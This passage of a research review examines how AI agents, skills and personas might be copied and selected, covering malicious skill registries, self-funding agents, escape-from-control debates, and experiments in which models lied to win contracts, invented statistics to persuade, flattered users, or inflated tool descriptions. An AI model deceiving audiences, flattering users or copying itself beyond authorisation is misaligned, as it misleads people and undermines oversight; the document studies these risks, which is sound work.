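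People also do little to remove risky skills. On ClawHub, 77.86% of listings had no stars or comments, although 85.06% of the readable ones showed signs of using sensitive powers, such as running commands or reading passwords. Xiong and Zhang asked experienced reviewers to judge 180 skills, and the registry's three automated scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of those the reviewers thought needed a closer look.

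Suppose the registry deleted every skill that one scanner flagged, once per round, and the scanner never flagged a safe skill. With the best scanner, 39% of the risky skills would survive each round, so they would have to leave about 2.6 times as many copies as safe ones to keep their share. With the worst scanner, 78% would survive, and leaving 28% more copies would be enough. A skill that is used ten times as often because of its description could easily have an advantage that large, if use led to copying.

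But harmful content isn't always copied along with the text around it. In January 2026, an attack called ClawHavoc introduced more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw's ecosystem. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed the attackers' program. Most of the many closely related skills shared only the legitimate instructions, and just three also contained the malicious part. Copying by other authors therefore seems to have done little to spread it.

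Memories are harder to study because owners have little reason to publish them, but they can carry mistakes forward. For example, an agent may note that a customer approved a refund but leave out that the approval covered only one order. If the owner gives that note to ten new agents, all ten inherit the error. Gong and colleagues caution that the same failure in related agents doesn't show that one passed it to another, since they may all have got it from the same model.

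### Posts and personas

Published text can spread even faster. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, launched in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million registered agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites work that found that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

Even a post with thousands of upvotes is copied only if other agents reuse its wording or ideas. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and came to follow the norms of their communities. An agent that writes more of whatever has earned votes is adapting individually. If it imitates other agents' popular posts, those posts are also being copied. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have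 to trace the wording from post to post.

It is also unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report in which the security company Wiz calls Moltbook a network "any human can control", because an exposed database had revealed millions of access keys. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents select when people leave them alone.

One documented case of copying involves personas, the characters that a chatbot adopts with a particular user. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a pattern that began spreading rapidly in April 2025. ChatGPT users reported that their chatbot had "awakened", and its persona often wrote about spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Many users then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat. Others saved "spores", descriptions of a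 specific persona that let it continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

Seeds copy personas between users and between models without any change to the weights. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half produced the right sort of persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds or starting a website. If all those projects spread seeds and half the seeds worked, each project would have to get about seven people to try a seed for the personas to replace themselves by copying alone.

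The personas may not have needed seeds to spread. Lopez thinks that GPT-4o produced them unprompted. Lopez also found users who were upset that others had apparently stolen their insights, which suggests that the same themes kept arising independently. The phenomenon cooled noticeably in August 2025, around the time OpenAI retired the model. This would fit if most new cases came from GPT-4o itself and relatively few from seeds, although the timing is only suggestive.

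A commenter on Lopez's post objected to calling the personas parasites, because people who believe that a chatbot is conscious and in distress have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. An account of how the texts spread therefore has to explain why people believe them. The objection is compatible with selection, since texts that convince people would still be copied more, but it means that users' beliefs partly determine which texts spread.

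*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the thing being copied is the underlying pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that patterns will specialise. Those that depend on a long private relationship with a user should do less harm than those that only need the user to post a manifesto, because an incapacitated user can't keep up a relationship. The essay proposes checking in late 2026 whether the personas still all look alike and appeal to the same people, which would be evidence against strong selection.

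### Agents that pay their own way

In all these cases, people or their companies still pay for the computing. An agent that paid for its own computing could keep running without an owner's approval, and one that also bought servers for its copies would be close to the ecosystem scenario.

The best-known attempt at a self-funding agent is Automaton, an open-source project from Conway Research, which is described with the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its creator, Sigil Wen, claimed in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) that thousands of these agents were already running autonomously and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to earn money. That would show that the agents can spend money, but proving that they fund themselves would require accounts in which their earnings cover all their costs, including servers. Wen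 also reports buying more servers for them, so at least part of their environment depends on a human investor.

If an agent earns $12 a day, spends $10 a day on computing and needs $100 to set up a copy, it can make one copy every 50 days. If a fraction $p$ of agents survive that long, each agent leaves an average of $2p$ agents, counting itself, so the population grows only if more than half survive. An agent with the same expenses that earns $9 a day loses $1 a day and can't pay for a copy unless someone subsidises it.

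*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technical components of self-sustaining agents already exist, including digital wallets, rented servers and automated ways of earning money, and calls such agents an emerging possibility. This is an argument about feasibility, and a population of such agents would be much stronger evidence. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent with its own cryptographic identity on a public blockchain. A person still funds the agent, and an operator holds its key. Planned extensions would remove these controls one at a time, and all of them together would produce a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator could halt. The paper therefore treats a way of voting to pause the agents as a prerequisite for letting them earn and replicate.

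### The July 2026 exchange

In a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry argues that today's AI is domesticated. But in a longer version of the argument, he finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape human control. The dispute is therefore mostly about when this might happen and how bad it would be.

Boudry uses a comparison with computer viruses to argue that an escape wouldn't be catastrophic. Boudry calls viruses and worms a natural experiment in self-propagating software, which has been running since the 1980s on a network that now has billions of machines. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected.

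Computer viruses are a useful but imperfect comparison for AI agents. Agents are easier to contain because they need either powerful hardware or access to someone else's model, which the provider can cut off, while a virus can be a tiny file. But a virus that alters its code usually disguises the same behaviour, and its human authors have to invent new methods, whereas an agent that can write software might invent some itself. Defenders have lived with self-copying software for forty years, but that experience is weaker evidence about how they would cope with software that also improves between copies.

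Alongside their appeal to precaution, Müller and colleagues wrote in their July 2026 reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledged that this ability didn't evolve, but said it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

That point matters more than the appeal to precaution. Boudry had objected to their comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic because the virus's lineage had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, and AI has had none. But an agent doesn't need that history if training has already given it the relevant skills. It would still lack the survival drive that selection in the wild produces, and Boudry expects that drive to take a very large number of generations to evolve.

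Boudry also criticises the precautionary principle for ignoring the harm of going without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He accepts that a stricter rule may make sense for catastrophic and irreversible harm. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so both sides would prohibit the most dangerous step. They differ over how urgently regulators should act on what developers are doing now.

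### Measuring evolvability

Eight days after that reply, Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would check five properties of a system. Three correspond to Lewontin's conditions: whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions, whether anything rewrites or recombines them, and whether rewards, sales, attention or the evasion of controls determine which versions last. The other two are whether the system can create new instances by itself and whether it can reach the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented servers.

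The five properties separate today's cases quite well:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Skills on ClawHub | Automaton, as its creator describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Yes, within an experiment | No, people publish them | Yes |
| What persists | The agent's code | Instructions and scripts | Code |
| Source of variation | A language model's rewrites | Authors' edits | The agent's changes to itself |
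| What selects | Benchmarks chosen by researchers | Users, agents and the registry | Ability to pay |
| Reach outside | Confined to a sandbox | Through any agent that loads them | Broad |

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools and models each version came from. Such records would help researchers who study skills tell whether similar skills share an origin or are alike by coincidence, which is now difficult. If a registry recorded each skill's parent and how many times the skill had been copied, researchers could use Price's equation to calculate whether skills with exaggerated descriptions are copied more than others, and how much of any change in the descriptions came from rewriting during copying.

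Rana and Singh would prohibit certain things outright, such as agents acquiring cloud servers on their own, but they set no threshold for how much heredity or selection is too much. A firm that tests two prompts a month and a program that tests thousands a day could both count as having a functional evolutionary loop. A useful threshold would probably have to combine the speed of copying with the share of copies that nobody reviews.

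Of the well-documented cases, shared skills come closest to open selection by that standard. Thousands of authors copy and alter them within days, no one sets a common goal, and agents do some of the choosing. But people still publish most skills, so this is closer to Boudry's picture of many independent breeders than to a wild population. It would become a wild population if agents began to choose, rewrite and republish skills for one another, and the versions that spread were ones that people had neither approved nor managed to remove.

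Strong evidence that whole agents are being copied and selected would be a lineage that kept growing for several generations after its creators had stopped paying for it and tried to shut it down. Its members would also have to differ in some inherited way, such as where they rent servers, that repeatedly led some to leave more copies than others. A single escaped copy wouldn't be enough, since it might run for a month and disappear.

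## Whether competition for an audience rewards deception

Copying the messages an audience likes can spread falsehoods that nobody wants, if those messages contain more falsehoods than the ones the audience passes over. Researchers have looked for this effect among simulated shoppers and voters, real people, and agents that buy from other agents.

### Training on the message that wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to win over simulated audiences. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion weights each and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each learned to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

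Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Every character read both, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that most characters picked. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments, which might teach it why a message worked. Both versions are one round of selection among messages, like a single step of the curated retraining loop with a choice between two outputs.

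The prompts told the models to be truthful. The sales prompt, for example, asked for a pitch that encouraged people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

To measure success, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. In the sales task, this was misrepresentation, meaning conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. In the other two tasks, it was "disinformation", which they defined as any number or statistic that wasn't in the source text.

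| Task and model | Trained on | Win rate | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
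| Elections, Qwen | Choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

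The harmful share rose in ten of the twelve rows, with the largest rise in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The changes in content could be small. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, one trained model put the death toll at 80, while the article had reported at least 78.

The best-known figures from this experiment come from its abstract. The social media figures all come from the same model and method, but the sales and election figures combine different runs. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain came from training on choices alone, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training on both choices and comments, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation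 and 12.5% rise in populist language. Qwen gained 2.4 points in that run.

Two results count against the idea that these models became more popular by being dishonest. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, but its pitches hardly sold better. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by up to 29%. Fine-tuning can also change a model's writing regardless of which messages the audience picked. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would have shown how large this effect was, but El and Zou did not do so.

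The falsehoods also can't explain most of the success. Even if all of the 4.79% of Qwen's posts with an invented number had won their contests, the remaining posts would have needed to win 55.4% of theirs to produce the overall rate of 57.5%. So the audience mostly rewarded something else, perhaps a livelier style, and selection for it may have produced at least some of the invented numbers as a correlated trait. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o caught most of the problems. When El and Zou checked 20 of its verdicts on social media disinformation by hand, they agreed with 18.

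Changing the audience also changed which harms appeared. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose at least as much on average, and misrepresentation and populist language increased again under every combination of model and method. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly. It's hard to tell how much of this difference is chance, because El and Zou ran the grader three times on each set of messages, which measures the grader's inconsistency but not how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

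El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained on choices and comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned from simulated shoppers carries over to people. It isn't evidence that people reward deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading.

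### Bidders who can't meet the client's terms

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, used much larger models and found much more lying. In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and a third agent, the client, chooses between them. Each bidder has information about its true abilities, costs and timetable that the client lacks. An auditor with access to all the information counts the false claims. GPT-4o served as both client and auditor.

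The published example shows why a bidder might lie. A client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can truthfully offer what the client wants. The client is also instructed to consider whether each bidder "explicitly promise[d] to meet the constraints", and the contest ends before anyone has to deliver.

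After winning or losing, an agent could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. The table gives the results for agents whose prompts neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Sessions with a false claim, before | Sessions with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
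| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Each of the six models made at least one false claim in more than 80% of sessions before revising anything. Revision raised that rate by four to eight percentage points. Competition among the agents therefore can't have produced most of the deception, which came from habits the models already had or from a situation in which an honest bidder had little to offer.

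The rise in win rates is harder to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. But in the single-turn contests that supplied the "before" figures, Qwen won 8% of the time as the first bidder and 4% as the second. Whatever caused this, the low starting points probably exaggerate the improvement. Two evenly matched bidders would each win half their contests, and no model in the table reached half even after revising its strategy.

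More lying didn't reliably win more contracts, either. When Kimi and Qwen debated each other over several turns, Kimi won 80% of contests if the prompt didn't mention deception and 66% if it allowed both models to deceive. Both made more false claims with permission, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of Kimi's own lies. It does show that permission to deceive isn't an advantage in itself.

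Ying and colleagues also tried steering how agents revised their strategies. On ten of the scenarios, they told some agents that lying was a disadvantage and told others that honesty was a disadvantage. Gemini won every contest after being advised to be honest, and Kimi won 90% after being advised to deceive. When the agents used their new strategies in nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of them with the deceptive strategy and 67% with the honest one.

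These results show that an agent can win after being told not to lie, but the winners given that instruction, Gemini and Kimi, still made many false claims. They averaged more than five per session, compared with just under four for agents that had received no advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of false claims.

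### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as "an evolutionarily stable strategy". The term comes from a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, and it has an exact meaning. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few individuals with a different strategy leave fewer copies and die out. Let $E(A, B)$ be the payoff to an agent using strategy $A$ against one using $B$. Deception ($D$) is stable against honesty ($H$) if

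$$E(D,D) > E(H,D)$$

or if these two are equal and $E(D,H) > E(H,H)$.

The Bidding Arena doesn't test whether deception is stable under selection. Nobody copied or removed any agents. Only one of the two bidders revised its strategy, and only once, which is individual adaptation. A test of stability would have to start with a population of deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones, and measure whether the honest bidders left fewer copies on average than the deceptive ones.

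Whether competition rewards deception depends on how much bidders earn from winning as well as how often they win, and a contract may be worth less to a winner who can't do the work. Suppose a deceptive bidder beats an honest one 70% of the time, and two bidders of the same kind each win half their contests. An honest winner earns the full value of the contract, 1, but a deceptive winner earns only $v$, because some clients refuse to pay for late or unfinished work. A lone honest bidder among deceivers earns 0.3 per contest on average, while the deceivers earn $0.5v$ against one another. Deception is therefore stable if $v$ is above 0.6.

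A lone deceiver among honest bidders earns $0.7v$, while the honest bidders earn 0.5 against one another. Honesty is therefore stable if $v$ is below about 0.71. If $v$ is 0.65, both strategies are stable, and whichever is common at the start stays common. In the Bidding Arena $v$ is effectively 1, because the client never finds out whether the winner told the truth. Deception could well be stable under those rules, but that would be because they leave out delivery.

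### What persuades real people

Experiments with people are a useful check on those with simulated customers, who have no money to lose. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims the models made.

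The most persuasive approach was to give people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. Across the eight rhetorical strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

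But the models became less accurate as they said more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62% of its claims passed fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. A person would therefore encounter between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

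However, the inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, and may have been slightly less so. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims therefore look like a by-product of saying as much as possible, though they misinform people just as much as intentional ones would.

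Two of the training methods in this study select among messages, and they had opposite effects on accuracy. In one, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The other method fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, and persuasion hardly changed.

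The second method closely resembles El and Zou's training on winning messages, yet it made the models more truthful, so training on what persuades people doesn't always make a model less honest. The models may have become more truthful because the winning conversations came from better models than some of the models trained on them, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this.

A position may also be hard to defend with true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to fact-checking. When allowed to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale by arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 by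 arguing against it. Participants were not generally able to resist the false side, and they rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory.

Costello and colleagues then added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The model's case against the theories stayed about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, but its case for them fell to 4.6 points. This was partly because the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed in 15% of conversations. In many of these, it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the restriction.

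Under the restriction, only 5.9% of the model's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8%, yet belief in the theories still rose. The model could mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. A grader that checks each sentence against a source, as El and Zou's did for numbers, would miss most of this.

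A further experiment tested four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, 40.7% of its claims were false, and belief rose by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time and raised belief by 16.1 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14.0 points. The models differ in many ways besides honesty, but those that invented more were not always more persuasive.

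Selection also depends on whether people pass on what convinced them. In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to post it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments in favour had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok 4 each raised the share willing to post in support by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

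A false message could therefore convince many readers even if few of them pass it on. This seems to conflict with the Twitter study, which found that users shared false news more readily than true news. But that study counted actual shares, while Costello and colleagues asked people about posts they had written themselves. People may be more careful when they write a post than when they share someone else's. If so, deceptive text has a greater advantage where copying takes one click.

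### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest commercial case concerns flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several scores the company already used in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

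Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of people using the old version. The users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the favourable results. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

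User approval thus shaped the model's weights and then helped determine which candidate the company released. The company hadn't wanted a flattering model and, as Boudry would expect, removed it quickly once it recognised the problem. But by then it had released the model to a very large number of users, using a selection method that favoured flattery.

Flattery shows how the timing of feedback affects what gets selected. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery isn't always deception, since praise can be deserved and encouragement needn't contradict any evidence.

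### Agents that choose among sellers

Agents increasingly buy products and choose tools for people. These agents could make deception less profitable because they can read every word of a product listing and compare dozens of listings without getting tired.

An early study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), found that sellers could increase sales to AI shoppers without inventing anything. In a mock online shop, an AI shopper chose one of eight similar products. A seller agent then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopper, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of cases, the new description made no significant difference. In the rest, the effect was large. For example, a mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points in market share when GPT-4.1 was the shopper. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on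 the shopper.

The AI shoppers also responded to information that a seller can't simply write. A product with a 10% chance of being bought would have a 15% to 20% chance if its average customer rating were a tenth of a star higher. But the shoppers were also biased by a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose the same product in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right-hand corner.

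Agents can be very credulous when they have no ratings to look at. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that did the same thing. When they added a line to one tool's description calling it the most effective tool for the purpose and saying to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. The claim that it was the most effective was false, because the tools were identical.

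Some unsupported claims worked much better than others. When a tool's description called it "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used it about four times as often as an otherwise identical tool, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used it less than twice as often. A claim that 100,000 people trusted the tool slightly increased GPT-4.1's use of it and made no difference to Qwen's. A seller that copied whatever worked would therefore make different false claims to different buyers.

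Faghih and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, so their results show which descriptions would get a tool chosen, but not what a seller agent would write. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents write the descriptions. The researchers took ten real data-collection tools that advertise Amazon data and ten that advertise Instagram data, and ran each on 30 products or accounts to find out which of 12 kinds of information, such as price or follower count, it could return. Buyer agents then read descriptions of at most 300 characters and chose a tool for each of 360 questions.

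Each tool had a seller agent, which could rewrite the description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a real record of its tool's output, the rival descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions said only that its objective was to be selected more often. Tang and colleagues compared five models as sellers. The results for the Amazon tools were:

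| | Original descriptions | Four of the seller models | Gemini 3.8 Flash as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per description that the tool usually can't fulfil | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Claims per description that the seller's own record contradicts | 0.5 | 0.8 or fewer | 4.7 |
| Questions for which buyers chose a tool that could answer | 87–89% | At most 7 points below the start | 29–31% |

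All five models came to promise more than their tools could deliver, which Tang and colleagues call toolflation, by analogy with monetary inflation. The second row measures deception more directly, because the seller had the contrary evidence, and the models differed widely on it. With four of the models, competition was mostly harmless to buyers. In 11 of the 16 markets where these models were the sellers, buyers had a higher success rate than with the original descriptions, because longer lists of features helped them identify the capable tools.

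With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions stopped being useful. The sellers copied the most popular rivals, a pattern called payoff-biased imitation, and in one round six tools opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, and for 61–79% of questions they chose whichever was listed first. Their success rate on the Amazon questions fell to about the level of random choice, 28%. The best tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

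Of these experiments, this one comes closest to selection among messages in an open market, because text spread to other sellers when it was popular. The sellers themselves weren't selected, since every tool stayed on sale however badly it did. The models' initial tendencies mattered more than the competition. All five had the same incentive, but the four restrained models never learned to exaggerate as much as the fifth, even though exaggeration could benefit them. A market that also replaced unsuccessful sellers might behave differently, because a single unrestrained model could then displace the others.

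The difference between the models also depended on the prompt. In a shorter repeat of the Amazon experiment, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned restrained Gemini. Telling Gemini that its revenue depended entirely on being selected made it exaggerate more. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed restrained in both cases.

### When persuasion and truth part

Much of this evidence fits the simple account that false claims become useful when an agent runs out of true ones. Suppose each claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion, whether true or false, and an agent under competitive pressure makes 22 claims. It needs no false claims if 25 relevant facts support its position, but if only 10 do, it has to invent 12 claims, which would add 3.6 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 0.3 figure comes from a correlation across rhetorical strategies. But the account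 would explain why a ban on false claims weakened the case for conspiracy theories but not the case against them, and why bidders who couldn't meet a client's terms lied so often.

It also explains why telling a model to fabricate brought no benefit in the political experiments. Those experiments used issues on which people reasonably disagree, such as immigration or taxation, so a model could find true statements to support either side. A fabricated statistic would replace a real one that worked just as well.

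The account applies only if the audience can't tell true claims from false ones before it chooses. Costello and colleagues' participants couldn't check claims during the conversation, and Tang and colleagues' buyers started each question with no memory of which tools had failed. A buyer that remembered would soon stop choosing a tool that never returned an answer. Repeated dealings and independent checks can therefore make persuasion depend on truth again.

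Competition for an audience does not explain some results. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Training may have changed these models in ways largely unrelated to what their audiences wanted. Competition also does not explain why sellers with the same poor tools and the same incentive lied so much more when run by one model than when run by four others.

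In theory, selection for persuasion should increase deception most among the agents with the least to offer. This happened among the Amazon and Instagram tools. Four tools on each platform could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions, and buyers never chose them when they had their original descriptions. When Gemini wrote the descriptions, buyers chose these tools between 867 and 1,926 times in each market. One of them, a database of sellers' contact details, couldn't answer any of the questions, and buyers chose it only in the rounds when its description called it a source of product data.

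## Whether competition for resources rewards taking more

An agent can gain an advantage without persuading anyone, by taking a larger share of something that other agents need, such as money, energy or access to a busy server. Taking more than its share where the rules allow it is different from gathering resources that its task doesn't need, or using resources to make more copies of itself. People often merge findings about these three behaviours. Most experiments test only whether agents take more than their share, which an agent could do without hoarding resources or copying itself.

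### A shared stock that can run out

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI assistants that work for different users and affect one another only through a shared resource. One example is an online service that slows down for everybody when assistants send it too many requests. Each user gains if their own assistant sends as many as it can, but all users lose if every assistant does so. Crawlers collecting training data for language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline with too many requests.

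Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. The researchers asked each model to describe a strategy that was either collective (in words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") or selfish (in words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic"). The model then turned its description into a short computer program. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. The programs played each game for 20 rounds and could not communicate. After each round, they learned how many of the others had cooperated but not which ones.

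In the shared-resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. A full stock holds four units per agent. Each round, a heavy user takes an equal share of whatever stock there is, and a restrained agent takes half as much. If $S$ is what remains after everyone has harvested and $k$ is the full stock, it regrows to

$$\min\left(S + 2S\left(1-\frac{S}{k}\right),\; k\right)$$

In a group of four agents, the full stock is 16 units. If all four show restraint and take 2 units each, the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one takes 4 units and the others take 2 each, the remaining 6 grow back to only 13.5. If all four take 4 units each, nothing remains and the stock never recovers.

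The incentive to take more depends on group size. The table is for a group in which one agent takes heavily in all 20 rounds while all the others show restraint.

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in a full stock after one round | 16% | 0.8% |
| Heavy user's total harvest | 46 units | 79 units |
| Total harvest of each restrained agent | 23 units | 39 units |
| Harvest per agent if everyone shows restraint | 40 units | 40 units |

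In the group of four, the heavy user gains 6 units and each of the others loses 17. In the group of 64, the heavy user nearly doubles its harvest and each of the others loses less than one unit. But all 64 agents have the same incentive to take more, and once more than a third of a group always takes heavily, the stock shrinks every round until almost nothing is left.

### Users who copy higher earners

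Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the six combinations of model and attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups. Each user then compared earnings with one other user, picked at random. With earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, user $i$ adopted user $j$'s combination with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' earnings and $\beta$ sets how strongly earnings affect copying. The main experiment used a $\beta$ of 1. Users with equal earnings copied each other half the time. A user with the lowest possible earnings copied one with the highest 73% of the time, and the reverse happened 27% of the time.

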